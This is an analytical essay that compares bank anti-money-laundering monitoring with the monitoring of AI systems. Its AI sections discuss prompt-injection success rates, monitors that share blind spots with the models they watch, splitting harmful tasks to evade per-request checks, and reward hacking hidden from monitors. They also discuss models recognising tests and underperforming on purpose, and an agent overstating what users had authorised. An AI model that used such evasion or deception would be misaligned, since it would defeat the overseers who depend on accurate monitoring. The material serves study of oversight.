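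The biggest advantage AI providers have over banks is that they can change the model they monitor, whereas a bank can close a dishonest customer's account but cannot make the customer honest. When OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this result does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

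Changing the model can matter more than monitoring it. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to attack coding agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. With an automatic monitor, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time without a monitor and 5.8 per cent with one. The monitor therefore prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still more vulnerable with it than the Claude models were without one. OpenAI had released a newer version of its monitor by the time Anthropic published these results.

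A provider can also withdraw a model and release it again with better safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier. In over 99 per cent of cases, the classifier blocks the attack technique that had prompted US export controls on the model. The fix protected every user of Fable 5 at once, whereas banks must deal with launderers one account at a time. Providers cannot do the same for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

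### When the monitor has the same flaws as the model it watches

AI monitors are often closely related to the models they watch, whereas a bank's software may be crude but is nothing like the customers it screens. Anthropic based the classifier that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Claude Haiku 4.5, uses Claude models to approve Claude Code's actions, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for misbehaviour by Mythos 5.1. If something in their shared training makes the agent treat a harmful action as acceptable, the monitor may do the same.

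Anthropic has some evidence that an agent's view of a situation can influence its monitor. When developers let the monitor read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, it got worse at recognising agents that had gone too far. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and that the agent's descriptions influenced the verdict. It now removes the agent's messages and the results, so the monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The agent can no longer argue to the monitor that a deletion is safe, but the monitor also can't see facts that would sometimes have shown that it was.

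Removing the agent's words doesn't remove blind spots that the agent and its monitor both acquired in training. The sabotage tests don't establish how common these are. Anthropic replaced its monitor with a stronger Claude model, yet Mythos 5.1 got past the new one in 14 to 22 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for an earlier Mythos model against the old one. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could Mythos 5.1 being better at hiding. Running other companies' models as monitors over the same records would help to separate the two explanations, though perhaps not by much, since Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies also share many errors.

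What a monitor examines may matter more than who made it. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the internal activity of the model it protects, with two classifiers that read text. On recorded attacks, the two classifiers' scores were more closely related to each other than the probe's scores were to a classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, probably because the probe reads internal activity instead of text.

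People's errors are not fully independent of AI monitors' errors either. In the study with 1,053 testers, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of them, but they refused only six. The commands the check missed were probably also harder for people to recognise. Adding a human to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

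A monitor's published error rates can also be too low if the AI model used to grade it shares its flaws. AI models graded the answers in Anthropic's weapons tests, and one decided which real coding sessions counted as purely defensive. If the grader and the monitor both label a harmful exchange harmless, the test records a correct decision instead of a miss. To find such errors, people would have to label a sample without seeing either model's verdict, and they would need enough expertise to recognise a dangerous answer that both models had missed.

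## Do launderers adapt, and would AI systems?

Launderers adapt, usually by changing who handles the money or which route it takes, and people who misuse AI have similar options. AI models can also adapt through training, which launderers don't undergo. If a monitor's verdicts influence that training, a model can learn to set off fewer alerts without behaving any better. Error rates measured on past cases don't account for either kind of adaptation.

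### Smaller deposits and borrowed names

Suppose Dennis Pruitt, the invented tile-shop owner, has $120,000 of the dealer's cash to deposit. He needs at least 12 deposits to avoid a report at the $10,000 threshold, or 18 if he also wants to stay below the $7,000 at which the bank's software starts flagging cash. If the bank lowers that second threshold to $3,000, he needs more than 40. Staying under a lower threshold takes him more time and gives the bank more deposits to notice. But smaller deposits also look more like an ordinary shop's takings, and a bank that flagged every cash deposit above $3,000 would flag most of the busy restaurants in town.

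Banks' records of alerts about split deposits don't show how often splitting works, because they cover only the deposits that software flagged, and some of those depositors were honest.

One tile shop can deposit only so much cash before an analyst asks questions, so a launderer with more to deposit needs other people's accounts. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to the US Treasury, Chinese laundering networks use Chinese students and property deals to launder cash for drug cartels. Each recruit has a real identity document, and a bank that sees one student's account doesn't see the others. But recruits want payment and can talk to the police, and large cash deposits by a student with no job are easy to question.

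### Chinese networks and the cartels' dollars

FinCEN published an analysis of these networks in August 2025. It covered 137,153 SARs from 2020 to 2024, which described about $312 billion in suspicious transactions, according to Cohen Milstein's *FinCEN Issues New Advisories* (2025). That is about 27,000 reports a year, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the SARs American institutions file.

*How Chinese Money Laundering Networks Are Powering Mexican Cartels* (2025) says that FinCEN traces the partnership to currency rules in Mexico and China. Mexico limits deposits of US dollars in its banks, so a cartel with cash in Chicago can't easily bring it home. China limits how much money its citizens can move abroad each year, so some wealthy people there want more dollars than a bank will sell them.

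A network can serve both groups at once, and they use it because rules have made their transfers harder. In a simplified version, the network collects the cartel's dollars in Chicago and hands them to a Chinese customer who wants to buy a house in America. The customer pays the network in yuan, inside China. The network spends the yuan on goods for export to Mexico, and selling the goods there produces pesos for the cartel. Nobody sends the cartel's dollars abroad through a bank, so there is no international payment that a bank might flag.

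The $312 billion is a poor estimate of how much the networks launder. The same money can appear in several reports as it moves between accounts, and some of the transactions may be innocent. The total also leaves out whatever banks failed to notice. But the reports do show that the networks still depend on American banks at some point, and software and staff there can sometimes spot them.

The authorities have responded slowly. FinCEN's analysis appeared eight months after the end of the five-year period it covered, while a network can replace an account holder within days. FinCEN has since received more than 500 reports that use its new key term for these networks, describing about $7.1 billion in transactions, some dating back to December 2018. ICIJ's article about Europol's 2023 findings reported that launderers were adapting to new technology faster than the authorities. FinCEN's advisory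 to banks is also public, so the networks can read the warning signs too.

### Does stricter monitoring stop the money or move it?

Colombia offers some of the best evidence on what happens when banks start to monitor seriously. In 2005 its financial intelligence unit received only 36 reports that could start an investigation. In 2008 the government ordered financial institutions to build systems for managing laundering risk. *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, compares municipalities where the authorities had seized a lot of cocaine before the policy with those where they had seized little or none. If the policy kept drug money out of banks, deposit growth should have slowed most in the municipalities with the largest seizures.

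After the policy, deposit growth slowed in places more exposed to the cocaine trade. Deposits had been growing by an average of 9.5 per cent a year, and that rate fell by 1.2 percentage points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much places differ) of extra exposure. If that gap lasted four years, deposits would end up nearly 5 per cent lower. The effect took 18 months to appear, and coincided with a doubling of the laundering cases that reached prosecutors. Banks had to build their own systems first, so putting the rule into practice seems to have mattered more than passing it.

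To test whether the drug money had simply moved to other parts of Colombia, Slutzky and colleagues looked at Colombian residents' holdings abroad. Launderers often move deposited money to another country to hide its origin, so the flow abroad should have continued if the money had only changed branches. Instead, residents' holdings in five places with a high laundering risk, including Switzerland and Jersey, fell by about 37 per cent relative to their holdings elsewhere.

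That is indirect evidence against relocation. Tax havens came under pressure for other reasons after the 2008 financial crisis, and that pressure could also have reduced these holdings. The money may also have left the banks altogether. In a footnote, Slutzky and colleagues suggest that launderers may have turned to illegal gold mining. Colombia's comptroller found that 63 per cent of the mining sector was operating illegally in 2011, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but much of that growth may have come before the policy. Colombia also went from almost no monitoring to some, so its experience is weak evidence of what a country with strict monitoring would gain from making it stricter.

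Launderers can also move to countries with weaker controls. FATF, the international standard-setter, publishes a "greylist" of countries whose controls it considers inadequate. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, studied the list's effects using monthly records from SWIFT, the messaging network for international bank payments. After a country was added to the list, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by 7 to 10 per cent, while the number it sent did not change consistently.

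Most of these payments are honest, and the records don't show which ones aren't. Some of the missing payments were probably wages sent home or bills for imports that cautious banks refused to handle. But if cautious banks had caused the whole decline, it should have been largest for payments from strictly regulated countries, and Collin and colleagues found no sign of that. Payments from other countries with weak controls were more likely to fall. Launderers may therefore have left the greylisted countries, but we can't tell from the overall decline how many did or where they went.

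*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, looks at crime as well as money. FATF evaluates countries at different times, which lets the researchers separate the effect of an evaluation from worldwide trends. Stronger policies reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4 per cent, mainly in the kinds of goods that launderers use. (An importer can move money abroad by paying $1 million for goods worth $200,000.) Trade fell less when the two countries' policies became more alike, so part of the fall may have come from the mismatch between their rules.

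The evaluations also increased detection of laundering cases by 37 per cent but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. Data on trafficking are poor enough to hide a small improvement. Still, a study of this kind should have found an effect if catching more launderers greatly reduced the crimes that produce the money.

### When is displacement worth having?

Displacing launderers to another route is a partial success if the new route costs more. The Dutch drug traffickers who sent couriers to Colombia paid many times the price of a bank transfer, and police can also seize a courier's suitcase.

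Professional networks can reduce that cost. Someone who launders for 50 clients can spread the expense of recruiting account holders and learning what banks look for. A Chinese network can also earn money from the person who buys the dollars, so it can charge the cartel less. Suppose moving $100,000 would cost a dealer $500 by bank transfer, $12,000 by courier or $2,000 through a network. If monitoring keeps him from using the bank transfer, it costs him $11,500 when the courier is his only alternative, but $1,500 once he finds a network. The Dutch records end in 2011, so they can't show whether traffickers later found something cheaper.

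The police may still gain when criminals turn to specialists, because arresting one network could disrupt all 50 of its clients. But a detective following one client's money has to separate it from the other clients' money.

Raising launderers' costs doesn't necessarily reduce the underlying crime. Colombia's estimated cocaine production rose 31 per cent in 2017, to 1,379 tonnes, even though the banking policy had made laundering harder. Production might have been higher still without the policy, but cocaine clearly remained profitable.

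### New accounts, divided tasks and open-weight models

A banned AI user can open another account, as an attacker in British Columbia did after OpenAI closed the first. Most users need only a login and a way to pay, whereas Pruitt could not return to his bank without a false identity document or a willing friend. AI companies could ask everyone for identity documents, which would stop some casual offenders, but a determined one could borrow or buy someone else's access, much as laundering networks use students' accounts.

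Dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking requests resembles splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, but information is harder to add up than money. Three deposits of $9,500 total $28,500 no matter who makes them, while a monitor looking at ten answers about chemistry has to work out what someone could do with them combined.

Suppose a monitor judges each of ten requests separately and has a 2 per cent chance of flagging each one. If the flags are independent, all ten requests will pass about 82 per cent of the time. Making the monitor sensitive enough to flag each request 20 per cent of the time would reduce that to about 11 per cent, but the monitor would then also flag a fifth of the identical requests that students and chemists make. Reading an account's whole history works better, because the combination of requests is much rarer than any single one, but this doesn't help a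 company that sees only some of the requests.

Dividing the task also makes it harder for the attacker, because someone has to know enough to break it up and combine the answers correctly. This may stop the beginners whom AI would otherwise help most.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in monitoring because no provider watches them. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Monitoring closed models can therefore delay an attacker, but for many tasks only briefly.

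Suppose a closed model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack in January, and an open-weight model catches up in July. Even perfect monitoring of the closed model would delay attackers by only six months. After July it would do almost nothing to prevent that attack, though it would still matter for capabilities that only the newest closed models had. Someone who switches to an open-weight model pays to set it up only once, whereas a trafficker who smuggles cash has to pay a courier for every suitcase.

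Six months may be plenty of time if defenders use the closed model to find and repair the weaknesses first. The same delay is less useful against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. The value of the delay therefore depends on the type of harm as well as on how far open-weight models trail.

Open-weight models also affect how much a provider gains from its own restrictions. When Claude Fable's safeguards block a hacking request, it usually goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so the attacker loses only Fable's advantage over the best model still available, whether that is Opus 4.8 or an open-weight model. If an open-weight model is better than Opus 4.8 at the task, refusing the request altogether would hardly slow down an attacker who can run the open-weight model.

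Many people who misuse AI won't run an open-weight model to avoid monitoring. Large models need expensive hardware or rented servers, and someone acting on impulse may give up when a popular chatbot refuses. Monitoring can stop those people even after open-weight models become as capable as monitored ones, just as bank monitoring can stop a launderer who doesn't know a professional launderer.

### When monitoring changes the model

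Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's attempts at a task and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns the score without doing the work, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may openly mention the shortcut. Developers might try to discourage cheating by deducting points for such remarks.

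Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong, from a small training run unconnected with any model that Google released. A penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, the model used terms associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), so anyone who counted only those terms would have thought the penalty was working.

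But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could therefore have caught at most 89 per cent of them at the start and 64 per cent at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

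In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

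Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't remove the problem. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that the problem can arise whenever a model earns points for finishing a task and loses them when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In the table's invented example, finishing the task earns 10 points. Honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time and cheating succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The monitor catches 60 per cent of open cheating and 10 per cent of hidden cheating.

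| Behaviour | Average score with a 10-point penalty | Average score with a 20-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 4 | 4 |
| Open cheating | 3 | −3 |
| Hidden cheating | 8 | 7 |

The smaller penalty already makes open cheating worse than honesty. Doubling it barely affects hidden cheating, which still scores best. The penalty would have to exceed 50 points before honest work scored best, assuming the monitor never makes a false accusation. If it wrongly penalises 5 per cent of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 100 points. Honest work then loses at least a point on average, so the model would do best by refusing the task. A bank that closes whole groups of accounts to avoid fines is responding to a similar incentive.

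Pruitt splits his deposits because he knows about the reporting rule and wants to avoid it. Training can teach a model to hide its cheating even if the model has no such plan. The model only has to cheat covertly some of the time beforehand, and training has to reward hidden cheating more often than the alternatives. In Google's run, about one shortcut in nine was silent at the start.

Baum similarly argues that training can reinforce reasoning even when nobody scores it. For example, an agent might sometimes persuade itself that a user's vague request authorises a forbidden action. If the action earns points, training reinforces the reasoning that led to it. This could help explain why Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what users had authorised, although Anthropic's monitoring results don't establish the cause.

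A developer can create the same pressure without penalties, by choosing between versions of a model. Suppose version A misbehaves in 1 per cent of sessions and the monitor catches 80 per cent of those cases. Version B misbehaves in 2 per cent of sessions, but the monitor catches only 30 per cent of those cases. The monitor therefore flags version A in 0.8 per cent of sessions and version B in 0.6 per cent. A developer who picks the version with fewer alerts will release version B, which misbehaves twice as often.

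As a precaution, a developer can keep at least one monitor out of both training and choosing between versions of the system, and use it only to measure behaviour. When the monitor finds a shortcut, the developer can repair the task so that the shortcut no longer earns points. Similarly, police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open because they can learn more by watching him than by stopping him at once. But if the developer repairs only the shortcuts that the monitor finds, the others still earn points, so even this monitor could become less useful over time.

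The UK AI Security Institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers rely heavily on staged tests to find out whether a monitor works and whether a model needs one. These tests are less informative if the model can tell them apart from real work, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that models increasingly can. Banks avoid this problem because they learn from real accounts and rarely test customers with staged crimes.

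Suppose an agent cheats on 2 per cent of tasks when it sees no sign of a test, and never when it recognises one. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the developer will measure a cheating rate of 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. If the agent also mistakes half of its real tasks for tests, its true rate falls to 1 per cent, so a suspicious agent may behave better in ordinary use. The developer can't rely on that, though, because the agent might stop suspecting a test when a task contains a detail that only real work would have.

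Training can produce this split behaviour. Baum argues that if developers reward obedience to safety rules in one kind of setting and success at tasks in another, a model that can tell them apart may learn to follow the rules only in the first. More safety training of the same kind might then improve the test results without changing what the model does when it carries out tasks.

A model can also hide its capabilities. Google's safety report covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model did badly on purpose and nobody noticed, the developer might decide it needed only light monitoring.

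Tests built from records of real work should be harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident is one example, though a model could still notice differences between a replay and the original. A developer can also check whether an agent behaves differently when its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. A large difference would suggest that the test results are too favourable. But a small difference is reassuring only if the agent writes down its suspicions, and penalising such remarks could teach it to leave them out.

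## What do fines and inspections make banks do?

Fines and inspections make banks report more customers. Whether the extra reports help depends mainly on how much the bank was missing before and whether the agency that receives them can pick out the strong ones. In the United States in the early 2000s, reports multiplied while prosecutions fell. In Italy a decade later, inspections led banks to file about as many extra useful reports as poor ones.

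### The "crying wolf" model

An American bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering. Takáts (2006) mentions the case in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* as one reason for studying why banks report so many people, and models the problem mathematically.

The model covers a single transfer. The bank can pay to look into it, which gives the bank evidence for or against laundering. That evidence is sometimes wrong, so the bank is never certain. It then decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time. Takáts assumes that a short form can't convey everything a branch knows about its customer, so the agency sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strong its suspicion was. The agency chooses how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it prosecutes a launderer whom the bank didn't report. Reporting an innocent customer carries no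 penalty.

The bank therefore weighs the fine it risks against the cost of reporting. In simplified form, it reports when:

probability of crime × fine > cost of a report

Suppose a report costs $1,000, and the bank has 11,100 customers who look even slightly odd. The bank estimates that 100 of them each have a 20 per cent chance of being launderers, 1,000 have a 2 per cent chance and 10,000 have a 0.2 per cent chance. If these estimates are right, each group contains 20 launderers. The agency has time to investigate 100 reports and picks them at random.

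| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if chance of crime exceeds | Customers reported | Launderers among them | Launderers the agency can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 40 | 3.6 |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 11,100 | 60 | 0.5 |

The largest fine triples the number of launderers in the agency's files, but the agency usually finds one or none of them. Takáts also multiplies the fine by the chance that investigators discover a crime the bank missed. If they discover one in ten such crimes, a $1 million fine has the same effect on the bank as a $100,000 fine that is certain.

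At the extreme, a bank that reports everybody gives the agency no more information than one that reports nobody. Takáts ranks this outcome below having no fines at all, because the bank has spent money on monitoring and paperwork for no benefit. If 10 per cent of transfers are criminal and the bank's sign is right 90 per cent of the time, his equations imply that selective reports lead to about 4.5 times as many prosecutions as reports on everyone, for the same average investigative effort.

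### Can the agency rank the reports?

The damage in the table comes from picking reports at random. If the bank wrote its estimate on each report, the agency could start with the 100 strongest and find about 20 launderers whatever the fine. The weaker reports would still cost money to write and could still harm innocent customers, but they wouldn't hide the strong ones. Banks and AI companies could pass on the scores their monitoring software already produces. However, a bank that wants to look diligent might exaggerate its scores.

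Real reports fall somewhere between these cases. A SAR includes a written explanation, so an investigator can judge its strength by reading it, but reading millions of them takes time. Weak reports mainly make it harder to find the strong ones that could start an investigation. They matter much less when a detective already has a suspect. A search for Dennis Pruitt, the invented tile-shop owner, finds the report about him whether his bank filed 10 reports that month or 10,000.

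The model also assumes that nobody can check the bank's judgement afterwards. By the time of a prosecution, an inspector can't reconstruct what a cashier knew about a customer two years earlier, so the agency punishes the bank for the miss, however reasonable its decision was. In 2009 dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro added a supervisor who can assess how hard the bank tried. In their version, smaller fines are enough.

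### Lower fines, or a fee for each report

A fine has to be large enough to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank, but small enough that the bank doesn't report everyone. Takáts thinks American fines had become too large and suggests cutting them. He also proposes a "safe harbour", in which supervisors would promise banks with good reporting records a set period without fines.

His other remedy is to charge banks for each report. If the fine is $100,000, a $9,000 fee would raise the total cost of a report from $1,000 to $10,000, and the bank would report only customers with at least a 10 per cent chance of being criminal. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to discourage weak reports, not raise revenue. But it would also discourage some correct reports. In the table's example, the bank would stop reporting 20 launderers in its middle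 group.

Fees may become more important as AI makes reports cheaper to write. In Takáts's model, a suitable fine exists only if reporting costs enough compared with monitoring. With the same 10 and 90 per cent figures as before, monitoring can cost at most 7.2 times as much as reporting. If a bank spends $300 to investigate a customer and $100 to file a report, the ratio is three, so some fine will work. If AI cuts the cost of filing to $10, the ratio rises to 30, and any fine large enough to make the bank investigate will also make it report everyone. A fee of about $32 per report would bring the ratio back within the limit.

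Surprisingly, the model implies that the government should lower fines when laundering becomes more harmful. After a terrorist attack, for example, the authorities investigate harder and discover more of the cases that banks missed. If the chance of discovery doubles, so does the bank's expected fine for a missed case, and the government would have to halve the fine to keep the bank's reporting threshold unchanged. The United States instead increased fines after the attacks of September 2001.

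### American fines rose and prosecutions fell

Takáts's American figures fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicious activity grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Meanwhile, prosecutions with laundering as the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing to avoid trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

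That complaint is good evidence of defensive reporting, but the figures are weaker evidence that it caused the fall in prosecutions. The fall began before FinCEN imposed its first fine of this kind in 2002. Other fines had been rising since the 1990s, but every American bank faced the same trend, so there were no unaffected banks to compare. After 2001 the FBI also moved agents to terrorism cases, which could have reduced laundering prosecutions whatever the banks did. Takáts assumes the amount of laundering stayed constant, but the most detailed estimate he cites stops in 2000, before most of the fall in prosecutions.

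### Italian inspections

Italy allows a better test because inspectors visited only some banks. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, when inspectors visited 325 of them. It compared inspected banks with similar ones that had no inspection, and attributed an increase in reports of about 18 per cent to the visit. The raw increase was larger, from an average of 22 reports a quarter before the visit to 40 after it, but inspectors may choose larger banks, and reporting could have grown anyway.

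The Italian financial intelligence unit rates every report from 0 to 5. About half of the extra reports prompted by inspections received a rating of 3 or more, and the overall share of high-rated reports hardly changed. The inspections therefore gave the authorities more useful reports, along with a similar number of extra poor ones. If banks had simply been protecting themselves, the extra reports should have been mostly low-rated.

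After an inspection, banks filed 17 per cent more reports that they rated high-risk, but only 7 per cent more that they rated low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at finding serious cases, or may have wanted to appear so. The agency's own ratings don't show the same shift towards serious cases, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

Inspections alone had no clear effect on reporting. Reporting rose when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Banks apparently took an inspection without consequences as a sign that they were already doing enough.

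The researchers all worked for the Bank of Italy or its financial intelligence unit, the two bodies that carried out the inspections. A rating is also an opinion about a report, not proof of a crime. An increase of 18 per cent is far from reporting everyone, so the study shows that moderate pressure can produce useful reports, but not what a tenfold increase in fines would do.

### Lower standards, then a better computer

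An earlier period in Italy was less encouraging. In 2009 the country moved from fixed reporting criteria to a "risk-based" system, which asks banks to use their knowledge of customers to decide whom to report. This should have reduced needless reports, but *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) found that reports grew faster than banking activity over the next three years, and concluded that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence.

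The agency dismissed 7.5 per cent of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7 per cent in 2009, 13.1 per cent in 2010 and 4 per cent in 2011. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues credit the improvement after 2009 to a new computer system at the agency, not to better reporting by banks. The 2011 figure may be misleadingly low, because the agency was behind that year and analysed about 37 per cent fewer reports than it received from banks and other financial firms. But it still dismissed only 5.4 per cent in 2012, when it had almost caught up.

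The evidence that banks lowered their standards is partly circular. The researchers couldn't observe how much suspicion a bank required before filing a report, so they estimated it from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes. More reports therefore lower the estimated standard almost automatically. They also had no data on missed laundering, so their conclusion that it fell comes from their model. The jump in dismissals in 2009 is more persuasive, because the agency looked at the reports before dismissing them.

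These findings are compatible with those of Gara and colleagues, whose data start in 2012. By then the new computer system was in place and banks had had three years to get used to the rules.

### The Dutch exception that didn't last

The Netherlands once seemed to show that mild enforcement works. According to *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009), Dutch reports, excluding those from money-transfer firms, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Banks filed 5,900 of the 2007 reports, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48 per cent of those suspicious. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

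The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and hardly anyone had to pay it. American authorities had recently fined several banks between $24 million and $80 million. Unger and van Waarden think the two countries differ in more than their fines. American companies expect lawsuits and severe punishment, so they protect themselves by reporting too much. Dutch officials preferred to advise companies and had worked out the new reporting criteria with the banks' trade association. Unger and van Waarden doubt that fines as low as Takáts wants would be legally and politically acceptable in the United States.

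However, reports also fell because the Dutch government raised the threshold at which banks had to report certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000 in 2005. This would have reduced reports even if banks' attitudes had stayed the same. It is also hard to attribute the rise in convictions to better reports, because laundering had been a separate crime in the Netherlands only since 2001 and prosecutors were still building up cases.

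The larger problem is that few reports could also mean little monitoring. *From recovery to balance*, a 2022 review by the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, describes how the authorities later found that part of the banking sector wasn't doing what the law required. The central bank took action against several banks, prosecutors reached settlements with two, and 28 banks had to repair their systems.

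| Dutch banks | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 22,789 | 262,991 |
| Judged suspicious by the agency | 4,163 | 47,325 |
| Share judged suspicious | 18.3% | 18.0% |

After 2017, the number of reports grew more than elevenfold, while the share that the agency judged suspicious barely changed overall. It did vary in between, falling from 23 per cent in 2018 to 9 per cent in 2019. If the banks had already been catching most launderers in 2017, a much smaller share of the extra reports should have been judged suspicious. The agency bases that judgement partly on matches with police and prosecutors' records, so "suspicious" can mean that the customer was already in those records.

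The later stages didn't grow nearly as fast. Dutch courts convicted about 600 people of laundering in 2016 and about 1,100 in 2020. The four largest banks were spending more than €1.1 billion a year on the work by 2021, and they told the central bank that their reports hardly ever led to criminal cases.

### Why the results differ

In Takáts's model, rising fines first increase prosecutions and then reduce them. Dutch banks in 2017 and the Italian banks that inspectors reprimanded were probably still in the first stage. They had been missing a lot, so when they looked harder, they found good cases as well as bad ones. American banks in 2004 may already have been in the second stage, but the evidence for them is too weak to be sure.

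The agencies also handle reports differently. Italy's agency rates each report, and the Dutch agency compares reports with police and tax records before passing the suspicious ones to investigators. Both rank reports, which Takáts assumes is impossible. The United States relies more on investigators' own searches, which mostly help with known suspects. Italian dismissals fell after the agency changed its computer system, which suggests that an agency's own methods can make up for some weak reporting by banks.

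Inspections may also distort banks' decisions less than fines for missed cases do. An inspector can find untrained staff or a backlog of alerts and tell the bank to fix the problem. A bank fined for missing one launderer learns only that it should have reported him, and it may then report every customer like him.

### TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored

Too little pressure also does harm. In October 2024 the American arm of TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to launder money, and the bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to several authorities. That included $1.3 billion under a consent order with FinCEN, the agency's largest penalty against a bank. The order also required an independent monitor for four years.

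According to the Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Its software did not monitor domestic electronic transfers or most cheques. Senior managers had imposed a "flat cost paradigm", meaning that budgets shouldn't grow from year to year even as the bank did. One laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave its employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

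A bank can save money for years by monitoring too little. Suppose full monitoring would cost an extra $200 million a year, and without it the bank expects a $3 billion fine once every 20 years. The fine averages $150 million a year, so neglect is cheaper. A higher fine would change that calculation, but it would also apply to honest mistakes by a bank that already monitors everything. That bank might respond by filing thousands of weak reports.

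Regulators can avoid some of this conflict by punishing the two failures differently. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a bank's software scans its cheques, but whether an analyst should have believed a customer's explanation is a matter of opinion. A heavy fine for leaving transactions unmonitored gives a bank no reason to report more innocent people, provided regulators are lenient about reasonable decisions on the transactions it does monitor. Counting reports wouldn't reveal a failure like TD Bank's, because a bank can file thousands of reports while monitoring only a small share of its transactions.

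### Banks rarely learn which reports helped

Even a bank that wants to send only useful reports has trouble finding out which ones are useful. GAO, the US federal auditor, found in 2019 that banks didn't regularly receive feedback on how useful their reports had been. Investigators have good reasons for saying little, since telling a bank about an open case could alert the suspect, and the case may take years to finish. Several agencies may also have read the same report without recording whether it helped.

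As a result, banks hear much more about the launderers they miss than about the innocent customers they report. The bank in the earlier example reports 1,100 customers, 40 of whom are launderers. If it misses a launderer whom the police later catch, it may be fined, but nobody tells it that the other 1,060 customers it reported were innocent. A bank that adjusts its reporting standards in response to this feedback will keep lowering them.

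Dutch banks also told De Nederlandsche Bank that the agency's feedback was too limited to help them change their procedures. The central bank recommended that the agency explain why it considered particular transactions suspicious. It also suggested asking banks to report only "suspicious" transactions instead of the broader "unusual" ones, which should produce fewer and better reports.

The US Congress called for more routine feedback to banks in 2021, four years before the tax agency announced its programme. Such feedback could still mislead banks if it covers only the reports that police used. Police may ignore a good report about an unfamiliar kind of fraud because none of them understands it, and the bank would then learn to stop sending such reports.

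### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators published guidance to reduce needless work. Under it, a bank doesn't have to file a SAR merely because a customer's cash transactions are close to $10,000. The bank needs a reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rule. Pruitt's bank would still have to report him, because his deposits far exceeded the takings he had told it to expect, but a bank shouldn't need to report a restaurant that takes in $9,000 every Saturday.

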